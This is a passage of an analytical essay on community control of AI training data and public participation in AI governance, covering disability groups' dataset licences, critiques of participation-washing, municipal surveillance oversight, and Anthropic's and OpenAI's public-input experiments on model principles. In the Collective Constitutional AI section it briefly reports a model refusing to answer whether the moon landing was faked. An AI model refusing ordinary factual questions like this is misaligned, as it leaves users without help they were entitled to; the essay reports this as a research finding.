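*Terms of Care*, the November 2026 study by Choksi and colleagues, follows three disability organisations as they write their own licences. Each had curated 400 annotated photographs of its community to improve how AI image generators depict disabled people. The researchers interviewed each organisation's project lead for about 90 minutes, then held a joint 90-minute webinar on copyright and data licences. Finally, each lead spent an hour on a worksheet that broke a Creative Commons licence into separate choices about credit, permitted uses, restrictions, sharing of adaptations and community values.

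All three leads started from CC BY-SA, which requires users to credit the source and share adapted versions on the same terms. They preferred it to CC0 because they associated it with community ownership. Their later choices differed.

| Organisation | What it allowed | What it ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| A Kenyan group for people with visual impairments | AI research, accessibility work, socially beneficial products | Modifying the images, surveillance, pornography, defamation |
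| A second participating organisation | Media, research, education and AI development, with commercial use under consideration | Surveillance, discriminatory profiling, re-identification, stigmatising content |
| A large group for people with dwarfism | Uses that represent disability fairly | Pharmaceutical and entertainment uses, the media, for-profit companies |

The ban on pharmaceutical uses is the best example of a restriction that a standard licence would have missed. The organisation had long refused to let drug companies use its material to market treatments, because many members are proud of who they are and do not want to be "fixed". An outside lawyer might have banned pornography and surveillance but would probably not have thought to ban medical research.

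The worksheet also produced some awkward combinations. The Kenyan group allowed AI training but prohibited modification, even though developers routinely crop and resize images before training on them. CC BY-SA permits adaptation and commercial use, and does not allow added restrictions on work offered under it. A lawyer would need to turn these choices into a separate, consistent licence before the organisations could rely on them in court.

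The leads also had doubts about the licences. The Kenyan lead asked whether the terms were "just suggestions in the hope" that users would respect them, and whether Hugging Face or the organisation would have to monitor compliance. The lead from the dwarfism organisation also asked who would enforce the terms. Other worries were that broad wording might allow harmful uses or block helpful ones, and that the licences might work differently from one country to another. The study did not follow the datasets long enough to show whether these problems arose.

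Each organisation had also joined a project that asked it to release its dataset openly. The leads could set conditions on release, but they did not start with a free choice about whether to release the photographs.

### When a company ignores the licence

Suppose a company scrapes the 400 photographs of people with dwarfism, trains an image generator on them along with millions of other pictures, and sells the generator to a drug company. The organisation then sees an advertisement for a growth treatment featuring people who resemble those in the photographs.

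The organisation first has to prove that the company copied the photographs. Resemblance is weak evidence, because 400 images leave little trace in such a large model. A near-exact copy of one photograph would be much stronger evidence, but image generators seldom produce them. The EU's training-content summaries may not help, since developers need not list every small source. Download records would help if the host had made users log in. Otherwise the organisation might have to sue and ask the court to order disclosure, which requires money and enough evidence to start the case.

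The organisation must then show that it has the right to sue. Copyright in a photograph usually belongs to the photographer, so the organisation needs a written transfer from each photographer. Similarly, a broadcaster may own recordings of elders, but nobody owns the language or a centuries-old story.

A claim for breach of contract will be difficult if the company never agreed to the licence terms. A copyright claim looks stronger, because the licence does not permit copying outside its terms. But the company may reply that it did not need permission. In 2025 two US federal judges accepted, on the facts before them, that training language models on books was fair use. EU law allows commercial text and data mining unless the rights holder has reserved its rights in an appropriate way. If either defence succeeds, the organisation's ban on pharmaceutical use does not restrict the training,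 however clearly it is worded.

If the organisation wins, it could get some money and have the photographs removed from the company's dataset. Damages based on a normal licence fee for 400 photographs might not cover its legal costs. US law allows larger awards, but generally only for works registered before the infringement began. Getting the model deleted would be harder. The US Federal Trade Commission made a photo app company, Everalbum, delete face-recognition models in 2021, but that was a regulator acting because the company had deceived users, not a community enforcing a licence. The people in the photographs might have privacy claims too, though each would normally have to bring their own. The organisation's best hope may be that bad publicity persuades the drug company to withdraw the advertisement.

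Te Hiku would be in a stronger position against a customer who misused its tools, because it would know who the customer was, have a signed agreement and be able to cut off access. The Mozilla Data Collective offers some of this protection, since downloaders enter a binding agreement. But that agreement is with the platform, so a community might depend on the platform to act. As of November 2025, Mozilla Data Collective's *Terms of Service* (2025) also sent uploaders' disputes to individual arbitration and ruled out class actions, so several communities with the same complaint against the platform could not have sued it together. Those terms predate the separate company and may have changed.

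The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples affirms a right to control traditional knowledge, but, as the Te Kotahi Research Institute (2024) points out, it creates no direct means of enforcement. This supports OCAP's emphasis on possession, because a community has far more power over its data before a company copies it than afterwards.

### Who speaks for the community, and who can refuse

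Even when a community organisation holds the data, it can be unclear who should decide about it. The answer is unusually clear for Te Hiku's own archive, because five identifiable tribes own the organisation. It is less clear for the Māori language as a whole, which other tribes also speak, and some of their speakers contributed recordings from around the country. Carnegie Endowment research on African language projects, including Masakhane, likewise found groups with distinct and often conflicting interests. Some Indigenous groups can use a digital label to mark data in which several communities have rights. Kukutai describes it as one of a set of labels that communities use to state their expectations to data users. Outsiders can see from the label that a claim is shared, but it does not resolve disagreements between the communities.

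Formal leaders may also have less control than they appear to. In the dwarfism organisation, an elected board makes the major decisions, but long-standing members "pull extra weight", and a conference committee moved registration data to a system the board could not access. In the licensing exercise, the project leads made the final choices, and the researchers did not observe the wider membership deliberating. One lead worried about leading the community "astray". A company that negotiated with any of these people could truthfully say it had dealt with the community, even if most members knew nothing about the negotiations.

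Members who disagree can have a hard time. When the same organisation expressed support for Black Lives Matter, some members objected publicly and others filed complaints. The organisation put some people on probation, and five years later they were only beginning to return. That dispute was not about data, but someone who opposed a data deal might reasonably hesitate to speak up.

Members who disagree with a community's decision about its data may want to share less than it allows, or more. A member who wants their photograph left out has a strong claim, and a community can respect it by asking for individual consent as well as collective approval. A member who wants to share more is harder to satisfy. A Māori speaker can contribute recordings of their own speech to Common Voice, but if they think the whole archive should be open, they have to persuade everyone else. Supporters of collective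 authority accept this restriction because releasing the archive would override every member who had relied on its protection. Their case is much weaker if members cannot vote, appeal or see the reasons for a decision.

The most serious practical objection is that restricting data may leave small languages with worse technology. Developers train on the data they can get, so if a community withholds its speech, general voice assistants may never handle its language well. Te Hiku's position contains some tension. Its chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, has criticised global companies for lagging in Māori pronunciation, according to RNZ's *Why Google Maps can't pronounce Māori place names* (2024). But Te Hiku's licence forbids using its tools to build the collections of Māori speech that would help those companies improve.

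Jones could fairly reply that the companies are free to negotiate. Tarkowski adds that open release can leave local developers worse off, because large companies can combine the data with other sources and sell a better product before a local team has built anything. But this argument applies only where there is a local team. Te Hiku had an archive, public funding and 11 people on its data science project in 2024. If a language has 3,000 speakers and no such organisation, they may have to choose between a foreign company's tool and no tool at all, and could sensibly prefer the first. NOODL is a middle course for them, since developers in poorer countries can start work at once under it, while those in richer countries are asked for something in return. Only one dataset was under the licence in April 2026, so there was little evidence on whether developers in richer countries would accept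 these terms or use other data.

European privacy law creates a further difficulty for data trusts. Citing work from 2019, *Terms of Care* states that people cannot transfer their GDPR rights to data portability and erasure to a trustee. Article 80 still lets a person authorise a nonprofit body to complain to a regulator or go to court on their behalf, and an organisation with written authority can often submit a request for someone. A trustee could therefore gather 5,000 authorisations and send 5,000 erasure requests at once, which would put more pressure on a company than individuals acting separately could. But it would be acting as each member's agent, so it could not use the rights of people who had never signed up or stop a member from making a separate request.

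The GDPR also does not cover dead people's data, although EU countries may make their own rules about it. Many of the elders in Te Hiku's archive have died, so even if the GDPR covered these recordings, a trustee could not use it to have those elders' voices removed from a company's dataset. Under the guardianship licence, Te Hiku can still refuse to hand over the recordings.

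## The case that participation without power changes little

Most AI projects invite people to take part who, unlike Te Hiku, have no archive they could refuse to share. These people label images, answer a survey or attend a workshop, and then the project team decides. Some critics who want affected people to have more power over AI argue that most of what organisations call participation gives them very little. If a company copied the patient forum's posts before asking members what they thought, these critics would suspect that it wanted the members' approval more than their advice.

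### Unpaid work and borrowed legitimacy

Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, point out that machine learning already depends on the participation of huge numbers of people. Their main example is ImageNet, a dataset of about 14 million pictures that helped launch modern image recognition. Photographers took the pictures, web designers published them, and more than 49,000 workers in 167 countries checked and labelled them through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Web users do similar work when they sort photographs to prove they are human.

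Much of this work happens without consent, credit or pay. Sloane and colleagues want developers to ask for consent, offer an opt-out or an alternative, and pay those who choose to contribute. That would address the complaint about unpaid labour, but it wouldn't give contributors any authority. A well-paid annotator who cannot question the label categories still has no say over the dataset. The argument for giving contributors authority is stronger for people who never agreed to contribute, since most jobs give workers little control over the product.

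Participation-washing means describing this kind of work, or a brief consultation, as a partnership. Sloane and colleagues reserve the word "justice" for long-term relationships in which the people affected help to design the system and benefit from it. They warn that making consultation compulsory can produce empty rituals. Some cities require public workshops before they approve a building project, and the experts who run them may ignore what residents ask for. A law that required a workshop before every web crawl could easily have the same result.

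Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022), in *Power to the People?*, find a much older precedent in British colonial rule. In the 1920s, administrators in Africa governed through local chiefs, which let them enforce colonial rules while claiming that local people took part in government. The comparison with AI companies is harsh, but in both cases involving people can make a decision look legitimate without letting them change it.

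Birhane and colleagues also worry about projects that communities run themselves. More than 400 people from over 20 countries joined a Masakhane project on machine translation for African languages. They voted on meeting agendas, moved freely between roles and could object to proposals. Yet a company with more computing power could use the results to improve its own products, and might come to be seen as the authority on those languages. This problem differs from participation-washing because the members did control the project, but they could lose control over its results. Te Hiku restricts access to its data for this reason.

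### Participation without enforceable rights

*Beyond Participatory AI* (Maas and Moreno Inglés, 2024) argues that participation lacks "teeth" as long as developers control it. Developers usually decide whom to invite, which suggestions are relevant and when the process ends. Participants therefore depend on the developers' goodwill, even when the developers behave well. The paper compares them to the subjects of a benevolent dictator, who may be content but have no assurance about how the dictator will treat them next year.

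This argument concerns the relationship between developers and participants, so examples of companies taking good advice do not refute it. Even if a company removed every thread that forum members objected to, the members would have no protection if it reversed that decision for the next version.

Maas and Moreno Inglés think the EU's AI Act does little to help. Its recitals, which explain the law but do not themselves impose duties, suggest involving outsiders "when relevant" or "where appropriate", and leave the organisation to judge when that is. But they do not think a law could list exactly who must take part, because even two hospitals in the same country may work differently. They would instead require each project to include an independent person or body trained in involving the public, who would advise on whom to invite and check that developers took the input seriously. Developers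 would have to disclose what participants told them and how they used it, and participants could contest the result.

The proposal leaves open who would appoint and pay the independent party, and what would happen if a developer rejected a participant's challenge. Unless a regulator or court could order a change, the developer would still make the final decision.

### How often do participants get real influence?

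The best-known attempt to measure how much power participants have is *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023), which reviews 80 research papers and reports interviews with 12 of their authors. It places projects on a scale that runs from consulting people, to including them in discussions of options set in advance, to collaborating with them on new designs, to letting them own the design process. Most of the projects were consultative, meaning that the team collected people's preferences or values, often through surveys or interviews, and then made the design decisions itself.

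| Participants' role | Projects, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Helped to shape the user interface | 80 |
| Gave preferences or values through surveys, interviews and similar methods | 68 |
| Took part more than once | 18 |
| Helped to shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Had input into the model, such as its features or decision thresholds | 8 |
| Took part throughout the project | 3 |
| Could rule out using AI | 0 |

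The zero is weaker evidence than it appears. Delgado and colleagues selected papers that described the design of an AI system, and a project whose participants had rejected AI would probably never have produced such a paper. The figure for input into the model is stronger evidence, because the selection would not have excluded projects that allowed such input.

*Facing the ambiguities of participation in data-driven projects* (Fassbender, Kuehnlein and Henderson, 2025), the later review closest to data governance, covers 27 projects described in papers from 2012 to 2022. Outsiders helped to acquire data in 21 projects but took part in planning, when a project sets its rules, in only 5. Even the figure of 21 may overstate what data subjects did, since many of the projects reused patient records or earlier research data. *RelAItionship Building* (2025), a review of how participatory AI projects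 recruit people, found 24 projects that involved the people who would use a system to make decisions and 14 that involved the people subject to those decisions.

*Participatory AI Justice in HCI* (Lupetti, Zaga and Cila, 2026) says that most participatory AI efforts risk being performative, and that designers have often made the important decisions before they consult anyone. It cites earlier critics for this, including Sloane and Delgado, so it should not count as separate evidence. Mushkani's atlas looks more encouraging on governance, but it included only projects with documented influence. None of these reviews is based on a random sample of AI projects. Together they make it likely that participation in published work is usually consultation on narrow questions, but they provide much less evidence about commercial datasets.

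### How objections drop out of official records

Critics have been making these complaints for years, and many public bodies now hold workshops and hearings. In *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, Pandey and Saxena (2026) blame what they call the "legibility trap" for how little changes. An institution has to document participation to prove that it happened, so it counts meetings and sorts comments into categories it has chosen in advance. Worries about data security fit these categories, but demands to abandon the project don't, so officials omit or soften those demands and can still truthfully say that they consulted the community.

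Pandey and Saxena studied 22 documents, including contracts, evaluations, ordinances and meeting records, about three American public-sector systems. They used critical discourse analysis, a close reading of how wording reflects and supports power. Both researchers coded every document. They recorded whether residents' views appeared as quotations, paraphrases, statistics or not at all, where in the document they appeared, and which words officials used for public input and for their own decisions. They also looked for objections people had made elsewhere that the official documents omitted.

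Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced its Family Screening Tool in August 2016. When someone calls the county's hotline to report suspected child maltreatment, the tool scores the family's risk. The county later wrote that community engagement had been a priority and listed six meetings about the project. But the outsiders named in an evaluation of the process were mostly professionals, such as service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. Pandey and Saxena found no document in which the families scored by the tool appeared as participants.

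At the Allegheny meetings, people discussed whether the tool would collect new data, and presenters replied that it used only data the county already had. In separate research, affected families had raised a more basic objection, that the tool treats poverty as evidence of bad parenting. The county's ethics review focused on whether the tool predicted risk accurately, and a later evaluation measured accuracy and racial disparities. Neither addressed whether the county should use signs of poverty to score families.

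Detroit police signed a contract for facial recognition in 2017 without public input or the city council's approval, and used the technology with Project Green Light, a camera network. At a council meeting in September 2020, the organiser Tawana Petty objected that the city was using racially biased technology on Black residents while predominantly white cities were banning it. Councilmember James Tate defended the contract, saying victims of crime wanted every available tool, and the council extended it. Pandey and Saxena argue that this turned a demand to stop using the technology into one preference about public safety, which other preferences could outweigh.

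Detroit's council passed an ordinance in 2021 that requires a public hearing and a vote before the city adopts new surveillance technology. It makes an exception for "exigent circumstances", which the police would define for themselves. (Pandey and Saxena's introduction places this clause in Oakland's ordinance, but their detailed findings place it in Detroit's.)

Oakland, California, came closest to avoiding this problem. Its ordinance requires the city council to approve surveillance technology before the city acquires it. The council must first consider a recommendation from the Privacy Advisory Commission, a body of civilian volunteers, and then determine that the benefits outweigh the costs and that civil liberties will be protected. Pandey and Saxena attribute Oakland's partial success to four conditions: the power to refuse was already in law before any consultation began, the commission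 was independent of the police, the city had to justify each purchase, and it had to report every year. Residents won these rules through years of organising against an earlier surveillance centre.

The escape was only partial because the nine commissioners had no full-time staff to collect information from city departments. A 2021 lawsuit alleged that the police and the city attorney had failed to hand over documents the commission requested.

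### What the three cases can show

Pandey and Saxena can show how institutions describe dissent by comparing official documents with what people said elsewhere. Allegheny County, for example, could report extensive engagement even though the documents never mention the families concerned taking part. But three cases chosen for their differences cannot establish how often this happens. Nor can the documents prove that the categories caused the decisions. Detroit's councillors may have understood Petty and still disagreed, and losing a vote among elected representatives does not mean going unheard.

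Some of the evidence is also weaker than the theory. The account of the Detroit vote comes from a news report by the radio station WDET, which quoted Petty. It shows how a councillor answered the objection, but not whether the city's minutes left it out. None of the eight Allegheny documents came from a community group, and the research with families does not show that anyone raised the poverty objection at the six meetings. However, if the county did not invite the families, they had little chance to raise it.

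All three systems help public agencies make decisions about individuals or monitor them. None is a training dataset, but the mechanism could plausibly apply to datasets too. BigCode's removal tool treats an objection as a request to remove particular repositories, which doesn't suit a programmer who thinks the whole dataset should be opt-in. Some people who opted out told BigCode they would prefer opt-in, but its next dataset still relied on opt-out, which suggests that better records are not enough. The study would be hard to repeat on most commercial datasets because companies hold no public hearings and rarely publish their internal documents.

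### Why organisations hold back

Organisations may withhold influence from participants without meaning to manipulate them. The researchers Delgado and colleagues interviewed often wanted to involve people more deeply but lacked time, money or support from managers. One admitted that "participatory" could mean a two-hour session.

Connected by Data's *Demand and delivery of public engagement on data and AI* (2026) examines the same problem in British central government, focusing on justice and education. The organisation, which promotes collective decisions about data, interviewed eight civil servants and participation practitioners. It first asked them to complete a hypothetical story so they could speak more freely. Most described a culture in which officials feared the consequences of opening their work to public and media scrutiny. They also said that engagement needed a realistic budget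 and senior support, and saw the push for AI as a chance to make engagement more widely accepted.

The study's eight participants have experience of public engagement and are probably more sympathetic to it than their colleagues, so the study is a better guide to obstacles than to opinion across the civil service. Still, fear of scrutiny would help explain why a department might consult late and on safe questions. The study's conclusions are also more hopeful than those of Pandey and Saxena, who doubt that sincere effort can achieve much while officials fix the categories in advance. Connected by Data recommends independent evaluations of which methods work, and these could test whether extra money and senior support change decisions or only lead to more meetings.

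### Does influence require a veto?

Oakland's commission can only make recommendations, and only the elected council can refuse a proposal. The commission still has influence because the council must consider its advice before approving anything, which complicates the view that only binding authority matters. In London, the Independent Information Access Group also only makes recommendations, yet it sent a prostate cancer project back for improvement. Fassbender and colleagues describe a health data project in which patients helped write the procedure for handling data requests. Maas and Moreno Inglés could reply that advisers still depend on someone else's decision, but they depend much less on goodwill when the law requires decision-makers to hear them first.

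Some of Delgado's interviewees offered a weaker defence, that a little participation is better than none. This is true if a two-hour session can still change something, but not if the organisation then cites the session as evidence of public support, which a company that consults nobody cannot do.

Organisations can also design records that preserve refusals. In Mushkani's atlas, an entry counts as adequately documented only if it identifies who took part, at what stage, which decisions they could influence and how their input reached those decisions. Critics can attach comments and disputes, which are kept separate from the project's own description so that later edits do not erase them. A dataset's documentation could also list the groups that asked the developer not to collect their material, along with the developer's reasons for collecting it anyway. Pandey and Saxena warn that more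 sophisticated records may simply filter dissent more efficiently, but they also recommend that agencies publish demands not to deploy a system. Publishing a refusal makes it harder to claim that nobody refused, but does not oblige anyone to comply.

Giving outsiders binding power creates its own accountability problem. If a patients' association could veto a dataset, people who might have benefited from the dataset could not vote the association out. Vetoes also attract lobbying, and Fassbender and colleagues mention a shared database on chemical hazards whose organisers limited outsiders' role in governance for this reason. Birhane and colleagues accept that participation organised by private bodies cannot replace democratic politics.

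The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich goes further, arguing that participation is slow and expensive, can lead to worse decisions, and needs a stronger justification than AI provides. Himmelreich holds that AI is coercive only where it serves institutions that are already coercive, such as courts. Maas and Moreno Inglés answer that people can no longer opt out of AI, because medicine, finance and the courts all use it. This is a good reason for public control over AI in those sectors, but legislation could provide that control without giving a panel a veto over every dataset. Oakland's arrangement, in which an independent body advises in public and elected representatives decide, avoids much of the difficulty. A private company has no elected council, so a regulator or the company itself would have to make the final decision.

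### Signs that a process can change a decision

Someone invited to advise on a dataset can learn a lot by asking what the organisation has already committed to. Detroit's council heard Petty three years after the police signed their contract. *The urban right to AI* (2026) argues that participation in a city's AI projects should be part of commissioning and procurement, rather than begin with feedback on a finished system. By the same reasoning, the company should consult the patient forum's members before it copies any posts or promises a customer a model trained on them.

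Participants should also find out whether they can refuse a proposal, which they could not do if the company asked only which names to remove. Even without a veto, they could have some power to refuse if the company agreed in advance that an objection from most members would halt the work until someone outside the project team had reviewed it. They could also ask for an example of a proposal that the process has stopped or substantially changed, although a new process will not have one.

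Requiring the company to publish a response before training begins would help here, as it would with a mini-public, especially if the company had to quote objectors' requests to stop. Participants who thought the company had misrepresented them would need someone outside the project team to complain to.

Finally, the process needs money that the organisation cannot withdraw when it dislikes the advice. Oakland's commissioners had legal standing but no full-time staff to pursue missing documents. A company could pay a fixed sum in advance to an independent body, which would hire the facilitators and experts and pay participants for their time. If the company instead approves each invoice, the people running the process have a reason to soften their criticism.

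## Does outside involvement produce different data and models?

Participants can change a decision without changing the finished model much. If forum members persuaded the company to drop a tenth of their threads, the model might answer questions about their illness just as well as before, or slightly worse. Researchers could in principle test this with an experiment.

A fair experiment needs two versions of the same project that differ only in who made the decisions. The company could let its staff select threads for one dataset and let forum members select the same number for another. It would then train the same model on each dataset several times, because training runs can differ by chance. Both sides would also have to agree beforehand on what counts as a better result, because otherwise each could later choose a measure that favored its own dataset. Members might care most about how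 often the model reveals something that identifies a patient, and the company about how accurately it answers medical questions.

Large projects can seldom run twice, once with outside involvement and once without. BigScience let fluent speakers set the quality filters for ROOTS, but it did not train a second BLOOM on text that engineers alone had filtered. The experiment that comes closest to a fair test concerns a model's rules of behaviour rather than its data.

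### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public input into technology, trained two language models that differed only in their written principles. Anthropic had written one set, and members of the public supplied the other (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, *Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024).

Developers trained both models with Constitutional AI, a method in which a list of principles, the "constitution", guides part of the training. The model writes pairs of answers, an AI system picks the answer that better fits a principle, and developers train the model on those choices. A typical principle is "Choose the response that is most respectful".

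The researchers recruited 1,002 US adults who resembled the population in age, gender, income and region. They could not balance the sample by race because the survey company's tools did not track it. They also screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, since pilot participants without that background had produced poor data. In March 2023, 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT, so the screening could have excluded a large minority.

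Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own for others to vote on. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements. Participants cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each, and submitted 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after the researchers removed duplicate, nonsensical, hateful and irrelevant ones. Participants did not discuss the statements with one another, so the exercise was participatory but not deliberative in the way the OneLondon summit was.

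Statements counted as "irrelevant" if a constitution could not put them into effect, such as a demand that the AI report illegal activity. A statement asking Anthropic to stop training on private posts would presumably have been removed too. Pandey and Saxena found a similar problem in public records, where demands that did not fit the official categories disappeared. In the constitution project, however, the researchers set their criteria for removing statements in advance and published the voting data for others to check.

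### How the researchers selected statements

Polis sorts participants into opinion groups according to how they vote, and in this case it found two. The researchers then gave each statement a score for group-aware consensus (GAC):

GAC(s) = ∏ P(agree | g, s), multiplied over every opinion group g

Here s is the statement, and P(agree | g, s) is the estimated probability that a randomly chosen member of group g agrees with it. The score ranges from 0, when nobody in at least one group agrees, to 1, when everyone in every group agrees. The researchers included statements that scored about 0.723 or higher.

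Suppose the two groups are the same size. If 99% of one group and 72% of the other support a statement, it scores 0.99 × 0.72 = 0.713 and fails. If 85.5% of each group support it, it scores 0.855 × 0.855 = 0.731 and passes. Overall support is 85.5% in both cases, but the first statement fails because the groups disagree more about it. In general, if support averages m across two groups and differs by d, the score is m² − d²/4, so a bigger gap lowers the score for the same average.

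The formula protects small groups by giving every group equal weight, whatever its size. If a statement has 99% support in a group with nine-tenths of the participants and 70% support in a group with the rest, it scores 0.693 and fails despite 96% support overall. People may reasonably disagree about whether that is fair. The number of groups also affects the score. A statement with 89% support in each of two groups scores 0.792, but if the software had found three groups with the same level of support, it would score 0.705 and fail.

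The researchers counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's constitution and took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95, partly to make the models comparable. The cut-off is therefore not based on a theory of how much agreement is enough. The median statement scored 0.70, so at least half of the statements were excluded. Some near the cut-off were probably excluded by chance. If participants had spread their votes evenly, each statement would have received about 139 votes, or roughly 70 from each of two equal groups. With so few votes, true support of 85% in a group could easily appear as 77% or 93%.

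Finally, the researchers merged similar statements and rewrote them as instructions, which produced 75 principles. Two or three people did each part separately and then settled their differences, trying to change as little as possible. They still had a good deal of discretion. For example, they removed repeated ideas from the public's list but left them in Anthropic's, where the word "harmless" appears six times. That may have given harmlessness more weight in one model than the other, which no member of the public chose.

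### How the two models differed

The public's constitution shared about half its ideas with the company's. It put more emphasis on objectivity, balance and accessibility for disabled people, and it more often described good behaviour than prohibited bad behaviour.

The full lists in Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* also show what the public's version lacked. Anthropic's 58 principles discourage medical, legal and financial advice, which the public's list never mentions. Four of Anthropic's principles are about not offending people from non-Western or poorer societies. The American participants' list asks for acceptance of different races and religions but has no equivalent to these. A representative sample of one country can therefore overlook people elsewhere whom the company's staff had considered.

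| Measure | Model with public principles | Model with company principles |
|---|---|---|
| Language and general knowledge (MMLU test) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K test) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness rating | 6 | 8 |
| "Harmlessness" or "harmfulness" rating | 0 | 22 |

The two models were equally capable on the knowledge and mathematics tests but differed more in social bias. The researchers measured bias with BBQ, a test that checks whether a model relies on stereotypes when the text does not give enough information to answer a question. The public's model had lower bias scores on all nine dimensions, including age, race, religion and disability. The reduction was relatively large for disability, which fits the public's principle about accessibility.

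The public's model's answers to survey questions were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of Americans in every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model more often declined to give a political opinion, which the emphasis on impartiality might encourage. A more representative group of authors produced this result perhaps because people do not necessarily want a chatbot to share their politics.

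The public's model was more willing to answer factual questions. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists think the landing was real, while the company's model refused to answer. But the researchers wrote some of these prompts to bring out differences between the constitutions, so the examples do not show how often ordinary users would notice a difference.

The last row of the table is hard to interpret because the score is labelled inconsistently. Human raters compared the models in conversation, and the researchers converted their choices into Elo scores, a rating system from chess. They call this score "harmlessness" in the text and "harmfulness" in the table, and in one sentence they interpret it as showing which model was more helpful. "Harmlessness" seems more likely to be correct, because they say elsewhere that the raters judged helpfulness and harmlessness.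 In that case the company's model did slightly better, though a 22-point lead means winning only about 53% of comparisons. If the table's label is right, the public's model was slightly less harmful.

### Public authorship or different wording?

The two models had the same underlying data, training steps and random seeds, so the constitutions probably caused most of the differences between them. It is less clear that public authorship did, because Anthropic's staff could have written a principle about accessibility, and it might have reduced disability bias just as much. Positive wording or a lack of repetition could also have had an effect, whoever wrote the list.

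One pair of models cannot separate these explanations. A better test would compare models trained on, for example, ten constitutions from different public panels and ten from different teams of staff, all of similar length and style. If the models trained on the public constitutions were consistently less biased, authorship would be the likely cause. If the two groups of models had overlapping bias scores, a developer could get the benefit by asking its own staff to write a better constitution.

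*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal paper, treats the public model's equal or better performance in the experiment as pointing towards more democratic ways of training AI. The equal scores answer one objection to participation by showing that public principles need not make a model less capable, but they don't establish that the public is better at writing principles.

The experiment did influence a commercial product. According to Anthropic's 2024 model card for Claude 3, the experiment was the source of a new principle on respect for disability rights. This is one principle out of 75, but the company's staff had not included it.

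Collective Constitutional AI let participants influence the principles that guided training, but not the choice of web pages the models learned from, which was the same for both models. The result therefore applies to data only by analogy. A company could hold a similar vote on its filtering rules, and the experiment makes it plausible that the public would choose somewhat different rules than the company would. But a filter operates on billions of documents before training begins, so its effects on a model could be much larger or smaller than those of a constitution.

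### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, describes how its models should behave in a public document called the Model Spec. In August 2025 it reported a survey of more than 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), participants, who did not read the Spec, each looked at 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each prompt, and explained their choices.

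OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same answers by applying the Spec. On average, participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. They disagreed with it most on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% is only a rough measure of agreement with the Spec, because the Spec leaves room for interpretation. The model had also already learned from data on human preferences, so its rankings may partly reflect what people tend to like rather than what the Spec requires.

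Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to adopt. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a page from a company that sells AI services, reproduces one of the adopted changes. The old text allowed "general persuasive political content". The new text allows political content for a broad or unspecified audience, regardless of topic, politician or party. Both versions prohibit manipulating particular people or groups by exploiting their characteristics. The revision made the existing rule clearer but changed it little.

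OpenAI declined one larger change and postponed another. Many participants wanted the models to write political content tailored to particular audiences, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. Many also supported erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI postponed until it had done more work on safeguards. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news summary, gives the same account and notes that OpenAI kept the final decision.

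OpenAI had a reasonable argument for going against the participants. Someone who ranks four answers to one request is unlikely to consider what would happen if millions of people made the same request. But OpenAI could have explained that risk and asked again. It did not ask participants to check the final proposals, and it acknowledges that it may have misinterpreted their views. It also said it was less likely to change rules higher in the Spec's hierarchy, so participants had the least influence over the most important rules.

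OpenAI consulted the public through a survey and changed a document in response. It did not train one model on the old text and another on the new, so the survey does not measure how public advice affected a model's behaviour.

### Developers' work in 2026

In a follow-up called *CoVal*, OpenAI researchers Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) tested whether participants' stated values predict which answers people prefer. They used criteria that survey participants had written or rated, such as giving both sides of an argument about universal basic income. For each of 986 prompts, they kept a full list, averaging about 15 criteria, and a shorter list of up to four highly rated criteria that did not conflict.

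The researchers then recruited 982 people, including 297 who had not taken part in the original survey, to rank new answers to 140 of the prompts. People preferred the answer that better satisfied the criteria a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When the researchers averaged everyone's rankings, the criteria predicted the order of about three-quarters of the pairs of answers, so they predict the average view much better than an individual's.

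This makes it more plausible that a model trained on public criteria would behave as the public prefers. But Hitzig and colleagues proposed the criteria for diagnosing models and did not train a model on them. The short lists also favour majority views, because they keep the criteria with the highest average ratings. The formula in Collective Constitutional AI could have excluded a popular criterion if one group strongly opposed it.

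OpenAI rewrote the Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, including harm minimisation and honesty (OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). By the company's description, reported in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work subject to both. In this arrangement, the public takes part as users and does not write the Spec. But OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is investing in public feedback, including collective alignment.

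Anthropic has also consulted more widely without repeating its 2023 comparison. In December 2025, an AI interviewer asked Claude users in 159 countries about their hopes and fears (Anthropic, *What 81,000 people want from AI*). The company has since held discussions with scholars, clergy and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups (Anthropic, *Widening the conversation on frontier AI*, 2026). These discussions could influence how it trains Claude, but nobody could measure the effect without a second model for comparison. The current constitution, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), lists several Anthropic staff and "several Claude models" as authors and acknowledges external reviewers.

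Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026), in *Living constitutions*, propose a way to preserve the disagreement that a consensus formula filters out. They would mark each provision of a constitution as settled, contested or underdetermined, and keep revising it. They have not yet tested whether this leads to a different model, but it would at least record the kind of statements that the 2023 experiment discarded, where it matters most who decides.

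### Who labels the data

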